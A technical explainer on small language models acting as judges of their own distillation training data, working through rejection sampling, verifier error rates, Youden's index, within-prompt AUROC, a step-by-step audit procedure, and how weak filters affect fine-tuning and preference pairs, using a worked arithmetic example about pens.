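# Small language models as judges of their own training data in distillation

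## Where a student's judgment enters a distillation pipeline

Knowledge distillation trains a small language model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. Developers use it to transfer some of the larger model's ability to a model they can run cheaply. A small student may have from 0.5 billion to about 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets.

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In classical distillation the student learns to reproduce those probabilities, so it picks up the teacher's second and third choices along with the first. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, set this beside sequence-level distillation, which needs only the teacher's finished text. The teacher answers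 a set of queries and the student trains to predict the answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the quantity that this training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}(S; D) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log P_S\big(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i, r_i^{(<t)}\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is a query, $r_i$ is the teacher's response to it, and $P_S$ is the probability the student assigns to the $t$-th token of the response, given the query and the earlier tokens. The loss falls as the student assigns the teacher's text a higher probability. The formula has no term for whether $r_i$ is correct, so training pushes the student toward wrong answers in the dataset just as it does toward correct ones.

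For that reason, many pipelines select among the generated answers before training. The judge is whatever makes the selection. An external judge can be an answer key, a test suite, a person or a stronger model. In self-judging, the student is the judge, so its own assessments determine which answers it trains on.

Data quality matters most when data are scarce. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) found that the gains from distillation shrank as the dataset or the student grew.

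### One problem, from prompt to test

One arithmetic problem is enough to show the stages. A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and sells 29 pens. How many are left? There were 12 × 8 = 96 pens, so 96 − 29 = 67 are left.

The pipeline starts with a collection of prompts, such as the pens problem. Some collections include answers. GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems, gives a final number for each, so the listed answer to the pens problem would be 67.

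Next, a model writes candidate answers, with some randomness switched on so that repeated attempts differ. Suppose it produces four:

- A: 12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 29 = 67.
- B: 10 × 8 = 80, 2 × 8 = 16, 80 + 16 = 96, and 96 − 29 = 67.
- C: 12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 29 = 77.
- D: 12 × 8 = 86, and 86 − 19 = 67.

C contains a slip in the subtraction. D contains a wrong product and a misread number, and the two errors happen to cancel.

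Pipelines differ in which model writes the candidate answers. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes a common recipe in which a teacher such as GPT-4 writes perhaps ten answers to each question. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta sampled answers only from its largest chat model, which has 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected answers. In other pipelines, the student writes its own candidates, and "distillation" means training it on the ones that pass the filter.

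The next step is selection. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) split every selection method into a utility function, which gives each example a number, and a selection mechanism, which turns that number into a decision. With an answer key, a candidate's utility is 1 if its final number is 67 and 0 otherwise, and the mechanism keeps the candidates that score 1, so it keeps A, B and D and discards C.

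Rejection sampling fine-tuning means sampling several answers, keeping those the judge accepts and training on them. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its name. The paper's filter did more than compare final answers. It also checked the written calculations in Python and removed solutions with false ones, so it would have rejected D. It then kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, so it would have kept both A and B.

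With 100 samples per GSM8K problem, the method raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B from 35.9% with ordinary fine-tuning to 41.7%. It did not help the 33-billion-parameter model (54.6% before, 54.5% after) because that model's correct solutions were too similar. The larger model produced far more correct solutions per question than the smaller one (88.7 against 53.3), but fewer distinct ones (2.78 against 5.25). An answer key can guarantee that the kept solutions are correct, but their usefulness also depends on how varied they are.

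Many tasks have no answer key. For these, developers can use a reward model, which is trained to score answers, often from human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this approach, in which the reward model ranks all the completions and the developer fine-tunes on the top ones. It adds that the literature poorly documents the practical choices, including which prompts to use and how to pick the reward model.

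In the simplest case, the student then trains on the kept answers with the loss given earlier. The alternative is to build preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt, with one labelled "better". Training moves the model towards that answer and away from the other. A and C would make a natural pair. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early case of a model scoring its own answers, pairs the highest-scored answer to each prompt with the lowest-scored one. A wrong verdict does more harm with preference pairs than in a plain filter. A filter that wrongly keeps C adds one bad example, whereas a pair that puts C above A also trains the student away from A's answer, 67.

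The last stage is evaluation, on problems that the student has not trained on. It should also cover abilities the student had before training. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) used standard fine-tuning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool-use data. Its accuracy on held-out tool-use tasks rose from 34.0% to 60.8%, but its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 53.3% to 40.3%. The grader for the final test should also be independent of the judge that chose the data. If the student filled both roles, a kind of error it consistently overlooked would be accepted in the training data and again in its test answers.

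### What a pipeline can ask of the student

"The student judges the data" covers four rather different requests.

| The pipeline asks for | On the pens problem | It can be informative about | It cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict or score on correctness | "Is 77 correct?", or a mark from 1 to 10 | Errors that the student is able to detect | Errors that the student repeats while checking |
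| Agreement among its own answers | Eight fresh attempts; keep candidates that match the commonest result | Slips that vary from one attempt to the next | A mistake that recurs in most attempts |
| The likelihood it gives a candidate | The probability of A's text, token by token | How familiar or surprising the text is to the student | Whether the text is true |
| Rewritten targets, with a worked solution in view | New training targets from a prompt that contains solution A | How a solution looks in the student's own terms | Whether the supplied solution is right |

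Of the four, only a verdict addresses correctness directly, while agreement is indirect evidence of it. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) drew four attempts per query and favoured queries whose surviving attempts reached the same final answer, on the view that agreement marks reliable reasoning rather than a lucky guess. This works if wrong attempts tend to produce different answers. But if the student makes the same mistake in the subtraction in five of eight attempts, the most common answer is 77, and agreement selects C.

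Papers usually express student likelihood as perplexity, which falls as probability rises. *TuneShift-KD* (2026), for example, filters its distillation data by a difference in perplexities. Perplexity doesn't measure correctness, since a fluent solution ending in 77 can be as probable as one ending in 67. A model's probabilities can help judge correctness when the right answer is already known. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) scores each of several teacher-written explanations by how much it raises a frozen model's probability of the recommendation known to be correct.

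Perplexity is only one way to measure difficulty, and other measures may work as well or better. *Comprehensive and Efficient Distillation for Lightweight Sentiment Analysis Models* (2025) compared it with a purpose-built difficulty score for choosing training examples. Perplexity did slightly worse, with an average F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) 0.8 points lower.

With rewritten targets, the student makes training material instead of choosing it. This is self-distillation. In the method of Zhu and colleagues, for example, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher copy has the correct response in its prompt, while the student copy has only the question. At each token of the correct response, training pulls the student copy's probabilities towards those of the teacher copy.

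Ordinary fine-tuning on solution A would treat every token other than A's own as equally wrong, including the first token of B's valid route through 80 + 16. The teacher copy can leave some probability on such alternatives. Correctness comes entirely from the supplied response, so if someone supplied C, the student would learn to answer 77 in its own wording.

Seeing the solution helps a small model. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model that continued from failed attempts reached a correct answer in 77% of cases with the solution in its prompt and in 37% without it. The paper also proves that a student working without the solution cannot, in general, match targets that depend on it. The advantage does not extend to every model size and use. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026)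 used the solution to choose between continuations, and success rose reliably at 1.7 billion parameters but not at 4 or 8 billion.

### Why use the student at all

The most obvious reason to use the student as a judge is cost. Judging a hundred samples for each of 5,000 problems takes half a million verdicts, and the student is already running on the developer's machine. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, note that human labels for a reward model can be prohibitively expensive, and that a developer already at the frontier has no stronger model to use. The second point hardly applies to small students, because a better judge than a 3-billion-parameter model nearly always exists. When a developer can't use one, the obstacle is permission, privacy or price.

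Model providers' terms restrict the use of their models in distillation. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement forbids customers, outside a "Permitted Exception", to use its models' output to develop competing models. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain a similar rule, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bar customers from using the service to train competing models. According to *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), all the major providers now take this position. A judge's verdict is also model output, so a cautious developer may avoid using these models to judge training data as well as to write it, though whether filtering data counts as "developing" a competing model is a legal question.

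*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil language model. Its developers let Claude, GPT and Gemini plan the work, write code and write the user's side of training conversations, but open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, wrote the generated replies that the Tamil model trained on.

A hospital that distils a model from patient notes may also prefer a judge on its own hardware for privacy reasons. The OpenAI agreement prohibits customers from processing protected health information unless they have signed a separate healthcare addendum.

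But neither argument favours the student in particular. A larger open-weight model run on the same premises could satisfy both, if the licence and hardware allow, and the Agaram team did roughly this for writing replies. The lack of an answer key doesn't favour the student either. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* points out that the filtering step in rejection sampling depends on ground-truth answers, which a developer who wants to train on summaries or advice does not have. That developer needs some judge, and the student is only the most readily available one.

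The reason to use the student in particular as a judge is fit, meaning how well an answer suits that student as training data. Song and Zheng review scaling experiments in which, for a fixed student size and amount of training text, improving the teacher helped the student at first and then began to hurt it. The best answer in general may be a poor one for a given student to learn from, and the student's own probabilities are an obvious place to look for this mismatch. These probabilities give information about suitability, so a pipeline that uses them to judge correctness is misinterpreting them.

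### The assumption, and what happens without it

Letting the student judge correctness assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Song and colleagues trace self-improvement methods to the intuition that a model may be better than chance at recognising a correct answer even if it often fails to write one.

The pens problem shows why that is plausible. Adding the 29 pens sold back to 67 gives 96, and dividing by 8 gives 12 boxes. The same check on C fails because 77 + 29 = 106, which is not a multiple of 8. This check doesn't repeat the subtraction that went wrong, but the student won't necessarily check this way. If it solves the problem again and makes the same slip, it gets 77, accepts C and rejects A.

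A student may find it harder to judge a teacher's answers than its own. When Song and colleagues paired different models as writers and judges, filtering helped more with stronger judges and less with stronger writers. Both trends suggest that filtering would help least when a weak student judges a strong teacher's answers.

Training itself will not reveal the problem. In the notation of Song and colleagues, rejection sampling fine-tuning looks for the model

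$$f_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log f(y \mid x)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat{u}(x,y) \geq \tau]\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a candidate answer, $\hat{u}$ the judge's score and $\tau$ the threshold for acceptance. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest. True correctness appears nowhere in the expression and can enter only through $\hat{u}$.

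If the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the filter shrinks the dataset without changing its share of errors. If it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, the developer would have done better without the filter. Either could plausibly happen with small models. Song and colleagues found that filtering by the model's own assessment brought no gain, or a loss, for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. This held for nearly every method of asking the model for its assessment, even though the models could solve some of the problems.

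A pipeline's developer needs to know how far the student's acceptances depend on correctness. Formal measures of a judge start from two rates: how often it accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate answers, of which 30% are correct, and must choose between two judges. The weak judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The stronger judge accepts 80% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. A developer who worried only about losing correct answers would pick the weak judge, because it rejects fewer of them.

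## Measuring the student as a judge before using it

The developer should pick the stronger judge, because far more of the answers it keeps are correct. Of the 1,000 candidate answers, 300 (30%) are correct and 700 are wrong. The weak judge accepts 270 correct answers and 560 wrong ones, so discarding 170 answers raises the correct share only from 30% to 32.5%. The stronger judge accepts 240 correct answers and 70 wrong ones. It keeps only 310 answers, but 77.4% of them are correct.

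The share of correct answers that a judge accepts is its true positive rate (TPR), written $T$ below. The share of wrong answers that it accepts is its false positive rate (FPR), written $F$. If a share $a$ of the pool is correct, then the accepted correct answers make up $aT$ of the pool and the accepted wrong ones make up $(1-a)F$. The precision of the kept set, meaning the share of it that is correct, is therefore

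$$P = \frac{aT}{aT + (1-a)F}$$

Subtracting the original accuracy $a$ gives the gain from filtering:

$$P - a = \frac{a(1-a)(T-F)}{aT + (1-a)F}$$

The denominator is the share of answers the judge accepts. If the pool contains both correct and incorrect answers and the judge accepts some of them, everything in the formula other than $T - F$ must be positive. Filtering therefore raises accuracy exactly when $T$ exceeds $F$. The difference $T - F$ is Youden's index, $J$, which is 0.10 for the weak judge and 0.70 for the stronger one.

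The sign of $J$ settles whether the filter helps, but $J$ alone doesn't determine how pure the kept set will be. Dividing correct by wrong answers in that set gives

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{T}{F}$$

so for a given pool, purity depends on the ratio of the two rates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) finds that this ratio also limits what a developer can achieve by sampling more answers until an imperfect verifier accepts one.

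Two judges with a similar $J$ can differ a lot in this respect. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), reports on a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives a $J$ of 0.50. It also covers AceMath-7B-RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, for a $J$ of 0.59. If 30% of the answers in a pool were correct, 52% of those the language model accepted would be correct, compared with 93% for the reward model. The rates come from different test sets, and the wrong answers shown to the reward model were artificial corruptions that may have been easier to spot, so these figures illustrate the formula but don't rank the models.

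### Why raw agreement misleads

A developer might prefer a simpler measure, such as how often the judge's verdict is right. On the pool of 1,000 answers, this measure favours a judge that does nothing useful over the weak one:

| Judge | Answers kept | Kept answers that are correct | Verdicts that are right | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 830 | 32.5% | 41% | 0.10 |
| Stronger | 310 | 77.4% | 87% | 0.70 |
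| Accepts everything | 1,000 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | none kept | 70% | 0 |

A judge that rejects every answer is right 70% of the time because 70% of the pool is wrong. If 90% of the pool were correct, a judge that accepts every answer would be right 90% of the time. Agreement therefore depends on the proportion of correct answers in the pool as well as the judge's ability. $T$ and $F$ each describe only one kind of answer, so a change in the proportions alone doesn't affect them.

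For this reason Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by $J$, or equivalently by balanced accuracy, which is $(J+1)/2$. Balanced accuracy is 0.55 for the weak judge and 0.85 for the stronger one. In one of their cases, where only 8.3% of the items belonged to the class of interest, the judge with the higher ordinary accuracy (90% against 85%) had the lower $J$ (0.49 against 0.61).

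Their advice is for judges used to compare models by how often some behaviour occurs, and filtering data has different requirements. In another of their cases, 200 of 1,000 items were positive. One judge found 40 of them with no false alarms ($J$ = 0.20), and the other found 50 with 20 false alarms ($J$ = 0.225). The second judge has the higher $J$, but someone choosing training data might well prefer 40 good examples to 50 good ones mixed with 20 bad ones. $J$ is a sound test of whether a judge is informative, but a choice between two informative judges should also consider the purity and size of the set each would keep.

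### The generation-verification gap

The gain from filtering has a name in the literature on self-improvement. Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap for a generator $f$, which writes the answers, and a verifier $g$, which scores them. For each prompt $x$, they multiply the probability of every answer $y$ by a weight that depends on the verifier's score, and rescale the results so that they again sum to one:

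$$f_w(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\cdot w\big(\hat{u}_g(x,y)\big)$$

The gap is then the change in accuracy,

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = A(f_w) - A(f)$$

where $A$ is accuracy averaged over prompts. In self-judging, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. For a plain filter, which simply drops the rejected answers, the gap on a single prompt is the expression for $P - a$ above, with that prompt's own values of $a$, $T$ and $F$. If every prompt in the running example had the same values, the gap would be 2.5 percentage points for the weak judge and 47.4 for the stronger one.

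A generator that is already 99% accurate has only one point left to gain, however good the verifier is. To allow for this, Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides each prompt's gap by its distance from perfect accuracy before averaging. For a filter on one prompt this comes to

$$\frac{P-a}{1-a} = \frac{aJ}{aT+(1-a)F}$$

The relative gap is the fraction of the missing accuracy that the filter supplies, 3.6% for the weak judge and 67.7% for the stronger one. If the stronger judge kept the same rates on a pool already 90% correct, its absolute gap would shrink to 8.6 points, while its relative gap would rise to 86%. Because the relative gap also depends on the pool, a comparison between students should report $T$ and $F$ beside it.

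*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses a closely related quantity, "verifier gain", which is the precision of the accepted answers minus the solver's accuracy. Verifier gain calculated over a whole pool can differ from the gap because prompts with more accepted answers count for more. Song and colleagues calculate the gap by rescaling within each prompt, so every prompt counts equally however few of its answers are accepted.

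### When the judge recognises only easy prompts

Suppose a different pool has 500 answers to easy prompts, 80% of them correct, and 500 answers to hard prompts, 20% of them correct. A judge accepts 90% of the answers to easy prompts and 30% of the answers to hard ones, whether or not they are correct. Perhaps it responds to familiar subject matter.

Of the 500 correct answers in the pool, the judge accepts 360 easy and 30 hard ones, so $T$ is 0.78. Of the 500 wrong answers, it accepts 90 easy and 120 hard ones, so $F$ is 0.42. The pooled $J$ is 0.36, and the kept set is 65% correct, up from 50% in the pool. But on any single prompt the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its within-prompt $J$ and its generation-verification gap are both 0. The kept set is more accurate only because three quarters of it now comes from easy prompts. On the pens problem, this judge would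 be as likely to keep the answer 77 as the answer 67. It is useless for preference pairs, since both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt.

The same illusion appears with judges that return scores. The usual measure for them is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten answers to each of two questions. For one question, nine answers are correct and all ten score 1. For the other, one answer is correct and all ten score 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5, which is chance, for each question separately.

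They then tested scores computed from five models' own token probabilities on problems from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Every score, on every model, was better at identifying the questions the model tended to get right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. On the second task, the scores were close to chance for GPT-OSS-20B and comparatively strong for the small Gemma 4-E4B.

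*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the arithmetic behind the illusion:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and it is usually tiny. Suppose the 1,000 answers above belong to 100 prompts with ten answers each. Of the 250,000 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, only 1,600 (0.6%) are pairs from the same prompt. With one answer per prompt, $\lambda$ is zero and nobody can measure within-prompt discrimination.

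*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case from predicting whether an AI agent's attempt at a task would fail. A predictor given only the difficulty of each task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945 but exactly 0.5 within tasks. Predictors given the attempt itself scored only 0.517 within tasks after two turns and 0.543 after five.

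A judge much larger than any small student has the same weakness. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across the whole dataset, but at 0.27 once each prompt's average was removed. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

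### The audit, step by step

To find out how well its student would judge answers, a development team needs a few hundred answers labelled by a trustworthy source.

1. Draw prompts at random from the collection the pipeline will use. Have the model that will write the training candidates answer each prompt several times, with its real sampling settings.
2. Label the answers with an answer key, a test suite or a qualified person.
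3. Collect the student's verdicts on all the labelled answers, using the exact instructions, settings and parsing rules of the pipeline.
4. From the whole sample, calculate $a$, $T$, $F$, $J$ and the precision of the kept set.
5. From each prompt that has both correct and wrong answers, take equal numbers of each, and calculate $J$ again.
6. Put an interval around both values of $J$.

The equal numbers in step 5 remove the advantage of easy prompts. If the audit took one correct and one wrong answer from each prompt in the easy-and-hard example, the judge would accept 60% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, and $J$ would be 0, as it should. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design for 15 models that judged one another's answers, with four correct and four wrong answers per problem where the models had produced enough of both.

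A balanced sample gives the wrong precision, however. If half the sample is correct, 53% of the examples the weak judge keeps would be correct, compared with 32.5% on the real pool. The precision in step 4 therefore has to come from the sample before balancing.

The audit should use the pipeline's real candidates because Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that judges recognised correct answers more reliably on easy problems and caught errors less reliably when a stronger model had made them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. A student that passes an audit on its own answers may therefore fail one on its teacher's. If the pipeline mixes answers from several models, the team should calculate separate error rates for each, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does for every pairing of answering model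 and judge. These rates go out of date once the student has trained on the first batch, because it then writes different answers and judges them differently.

The trusted labels need checking too. Rule-based answer checkers often reject correct answers in an unexpected format, and Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. Such mistakes make a good judge look worse than it is. If the checker wrongly rejected 10% of the correct answers in the running example, the stronger judge's measured $F$ would rise from 10% to about 13%, because the judge would accept most of the mislabelled answers.

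The team must also decide what counts as correct. Solution D to the pens problem reaches the right answer through bad arithmetic, so a student that rejects it would lose a point if the audit used an answer key. If the purpose is to teach sound working, the label should depend on the working.

### How many labels are enough

With $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ wrong answers in the audit, and independent verdicts, the standard error of $J$ is

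$$\text{SE}(J) = \sqrt{\frac{T(1-T)}{n_1} + \frac{F(1-F)}{n_0}}$$

For the weak judge with 200 answers of each kind, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.09/200 + 0.16/200}$, or about 0.035. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.03 to 0.17, so the audit shows that the judge is only slightly better than useless. With 50 of each, the interval would run from −0.04 to 0.24, and the team couldn't rule out that the judge does harm. The stronger judge is much easier to recognise, since even 50 of each would put its $J$ between about 0.56 and 0.84.

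Collecting 200 correct and 200 wrong answers can require more than 400 labels. When 30% of answers are correct, it takes about 670 random answers to find 200 correct ones. One can start with a smaller pilot of ten correct and ten wrong answers, the size that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) suggest in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They add one imaginary success and one failure to each rate when they compute intervals. Without this adjustment, a judge that accepted all ten correct answers would appear to have a $T$ of 100% with no uncertainty. The adjusted rate is 11 out of 12, or 92%. A pilot of this size can identify a judge as good as the stronger one, but it can't distinguish the weak judge from random guessing.

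The formula overstates precision when several answers share a prompt, because verdicts on them tend to be right or wrong together. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 among a verifier's errors on eight answers to the same prompt, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. If a student's verdicts were as strongly correlated, 200 correct answers taken four to a prompt would estimate $T$ about as precisely as 77 independent ones. For the same number of answers, it is therefore better to use more prompts with fewer answers each, though a within-prompt comparison needs at least one correct and one wrong answer per prompt. To calculate the interval, the team can bootstrap over prompts, as Landesberg did. This means drawing whole prompts at random with replacement, recalculating the statistic, repeating both steps a thousand times and taking the range that holds the middle 95% of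 results.

Once $T$ and $F$ are known, they also allow an estimate of how many answers are correct in a later batch with no labels. If the judge accepts a share $k$ of the batch, then

$$\hat{a} = \frac{k - F}{T - F}$$

This is an old correction from medical screening, and Lee and colleagues use it to estimate a model's accuracy from a judge's verdicts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate is unstable when $J$, the denominator, is small, so the correction needs a good judge. When the weak judge accepts 83% of a batch, the estimated accuracy is 30%, but at 84% it is 40%. For the stronger judge, a one-point rise in acceptance raises the estimate by only 1.4 points.

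### Thresholds and verdict formats

If the student returns a score, $T$ and $F$ depend on the threshold, and raising it lowers both. Collot and colleagues recommend the threshold with the highest $J$, chosen on different labels from those that measure the judge's final quality, because the best of many thresholds scores well partly by luck. For a filter, a stricter threshold may be better even if it lowers $J$. Suppose a higher threshold changed the stronger judge's $T$ to 50% and its $F$ to 2%. Its $J$ would fall from 0.70 to 0.48, and it would keep 164 answers instead of 310, but 91% of those kept would be correct. Whether that is a good trade depends on how easily the pipeline can generate more candidates.

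The threshold can be one number for the whole pool or a rank within each prompt, such as the top fifth of its answers. Ranking within prompts stops the filter from favouring easy prompts, but it also keeps answers to prompts on which every attempt failed. The choice can determine whether filtering helps or hurts. In the results table of Song and colleagues, Qwen-2 0.5B gains 3.4 points with the top fifth per prompt and loses 6.6 points with a fixed cut-off of 0.8. Their general statement that models this small gain nothing from judging themselves is therefore too broad for this model.

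Those scores came from a multiple-choice format. The student reads the problem and solution, and its score is the probability it gives to "Correct" divided by the total probability it gives to "Correct" and "Incorrect". This gives a finely graded score from a single token. The student can also write a short justification and finish with a verdict or a mark out of 10. Marks tend to bunch together, and in Song and colleagues' experiments the most common mark was 10 for every model they plotted. No threshold can separate answers that all have top marks. Landesberg found that GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100, so two answers to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons.

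Asking which of two answers is better avoids many of these ties. In a test on 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut Landesberg's tie rate from 60% to 4% and raised the captured share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%. The judge in that test was GPT-5, and a 3-billion-parameter student may lack the underlying ability that the new format brought out. Comparison also can't show that both answers are wrong. It suits building preference pairs, where the audit can measure how often the student prefers the correct answer, with 50% as chance.

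When a student compares two answers directly, their order can bias its choice. A student that always prefers the first answer would score 100% in an audit that always put the correct one first. The remedy is to show each pair in both orders and count a preference only if the student picks the same answer both times. Song and colleagues found that models chose the first answer with an average probability of 0.56, which they considered no serious bias. But the standard deviation across models and rounds was 0.12, so an individual student could favor the first answer considerably more.

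Some verdicts will be unreadable because the student exceeds its length limit or never states a conclusion. With capable judges, such verdicts can be negligible. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* reports 19 out of 413,581 on one benchmark. With a small student, the team should count them and treat them in the audit exactly as the pipeline will. Suppose the stronger judge gave a readable verdict on only half the answers, spread evenly over right and wrong ones. If the pipeline rejects the answers with unreadable verdicts, the kept set is still 77% correct but half as large. If it accepts them by default, $F$ rises to 55% and the kept set is only 41% correct. Zhou, Xu and colleagues count an unreadable verdict as half an acceptance, which is reasonable for comparing judges but describes a filter only if it accepts such answers at random half the time.

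## What a weak filter does to the data and to the trained student

Of the 830 answers that the weak judge accepts, 560 are wrong. How much harm they do depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. The developer usually fine-tunes the student on the accepted answers, builds preference pairs from accepted and rejected ones, or uses each verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning.

### Fine-tuning on the kept answers

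With the weak judge, 67.5% of the answers in the fine-tuning set are wrong, compared with 22.6% with the stronger judge. The student learns from the wrong answers just as it does from the correct ones.

Suppose the student learns to give right and wrong answers in the same proportions as the kept set. It would then be correct 32.5% of the time with the weak judge and 77.4% with the stronger one. If the student wrote the pool of answers itself, it started at 30%, so the weak judge gains it 2.5 points. But a student that could already solve half the problems would get worse by training on the answers the weak judge kept. A positive $J$ means that the kept set is more accurate than the pool, but not necessarily more accurate than the student.

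Models don't always copy proportions. A model that always gives its most probable answer can turn a slim majority in the training data into near certainty. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out the extreme case for a classifier. In their setting every example has a true label of 0 or 1, and a generator supplies a label that is wrong with probability $p$. A filter keeps correctly labelled examples with probability $\phi$ and wrongly labelled ones with probability $\psi$, which are $T$ and $F$ under other names. A linear classifier then trains on whatever survives. As the amount of data grows without limit, the classifier's accuracy depends only on which side of a breakdown point the error rate $p$ lies:

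$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

The classifier reaches 100% accuracy if the error rate is below the breakdown point $p_\star$, and 0% if it is above, because it then learns the opposite of every true label. The error rate in the running example is 0.70, so the classifier would fail completely with the weak judge, which has a breakdown point of 0.53, and succeed completely with the stronger one, which has a breakdown point of 0.89. With no filter the breakdown point is 0.5, so the weak judge raises it by only 0.03.

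Rearranging $p < p_\star$ gives $p\psi < (1-p)\phi$. The left side is the share of the pool that is wrong and kept, and the right side is the share that is correct and kept, so the condition requires a majority of the kept labels to be correct. For a pool that is 30% correct, the judge has to accept correct answers at more than 7/3 times the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. This ratio is 1.125 for the weak judge and 8 for the stronger one.

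The theorem doesn't carry over directly to free text. With two labels, every wrong label on an example is the same, so the errors always add up. Wrong answers to the pens problem can differ from one another. If the 67.5% of kept answers that are wrong were split evenly among 57, 77, 86 and 106, each would have about 17%, and 67 would still be the most common answer, at 32.5%. If most of the wrong answers were 77, the student would learn 77. A language model also has a finite training set and starts with knowledge from pretraining, whereas the theorem assumes a classifier with unlimited examples and no prior knowledge. For these reasons, it would be a mistake to predict 0% accuracy for a student trained with the weak judge. The theorem's conclusion that a pool with more errors needs a more selective filter does carry over.

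Feng and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices and generated 50 candidate answers for each matrix. At a tolerance of 1%, at least one candidate was correct for 60.4% of the matrices. The candidate with the lowest perplexity, a measure based on the model's own probabilities, was correct for only 19.2%, slightly below the 20.2% from a single greedy attempt. In a second experiment, on news summaries written by Llama-2, selecting with the stronger Llama-3 produced a worse trained model than selecting with Llama-2 itself. Their breakdown point, computed from each selector's measured rates, closely tracked final performance. This is a good reason to measure $T$ and $F$ instead of assuming that the better model is the better judge.

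### Preference pairs

Suppose the developer pairs an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same prompt, and labels the accepted one "better". If each prompt has the same 30% of correct answers and the judge has the same error rates on all of them, the pairs break down as follows:

| Labelled better / labelled worse | Weak judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong | 26.8% | 70.7% |
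| Wrong / correct | 11.9% | 2.0% |
| Correct / correct | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Wrong / wrong | 55.6% | 20.6% |

Only about 27% of the weak judge's pairs rank a right answer above a wrong one, while 12% do the reverse. The remaining 61% contain two right or two wrong answers, so they carry no information about correctness, but they can still do harm. A pair that ranks one wrong answer, 77, above another, 57, trains the student towards whatever else set the two solutions apart, such as length or layout.

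The ratio of correctly ordered pairs to reversed ones is

$$\frac{T(1-F)}{F(1-T)}$$

which is 2.25 for the weak judge and 36 for the stronger one. The share of correct answers in the pool has dropped out, so the ratio is the same for an easy collection of prompts as for a hard one. It exceeds 1 exactly when $J$ is positive.

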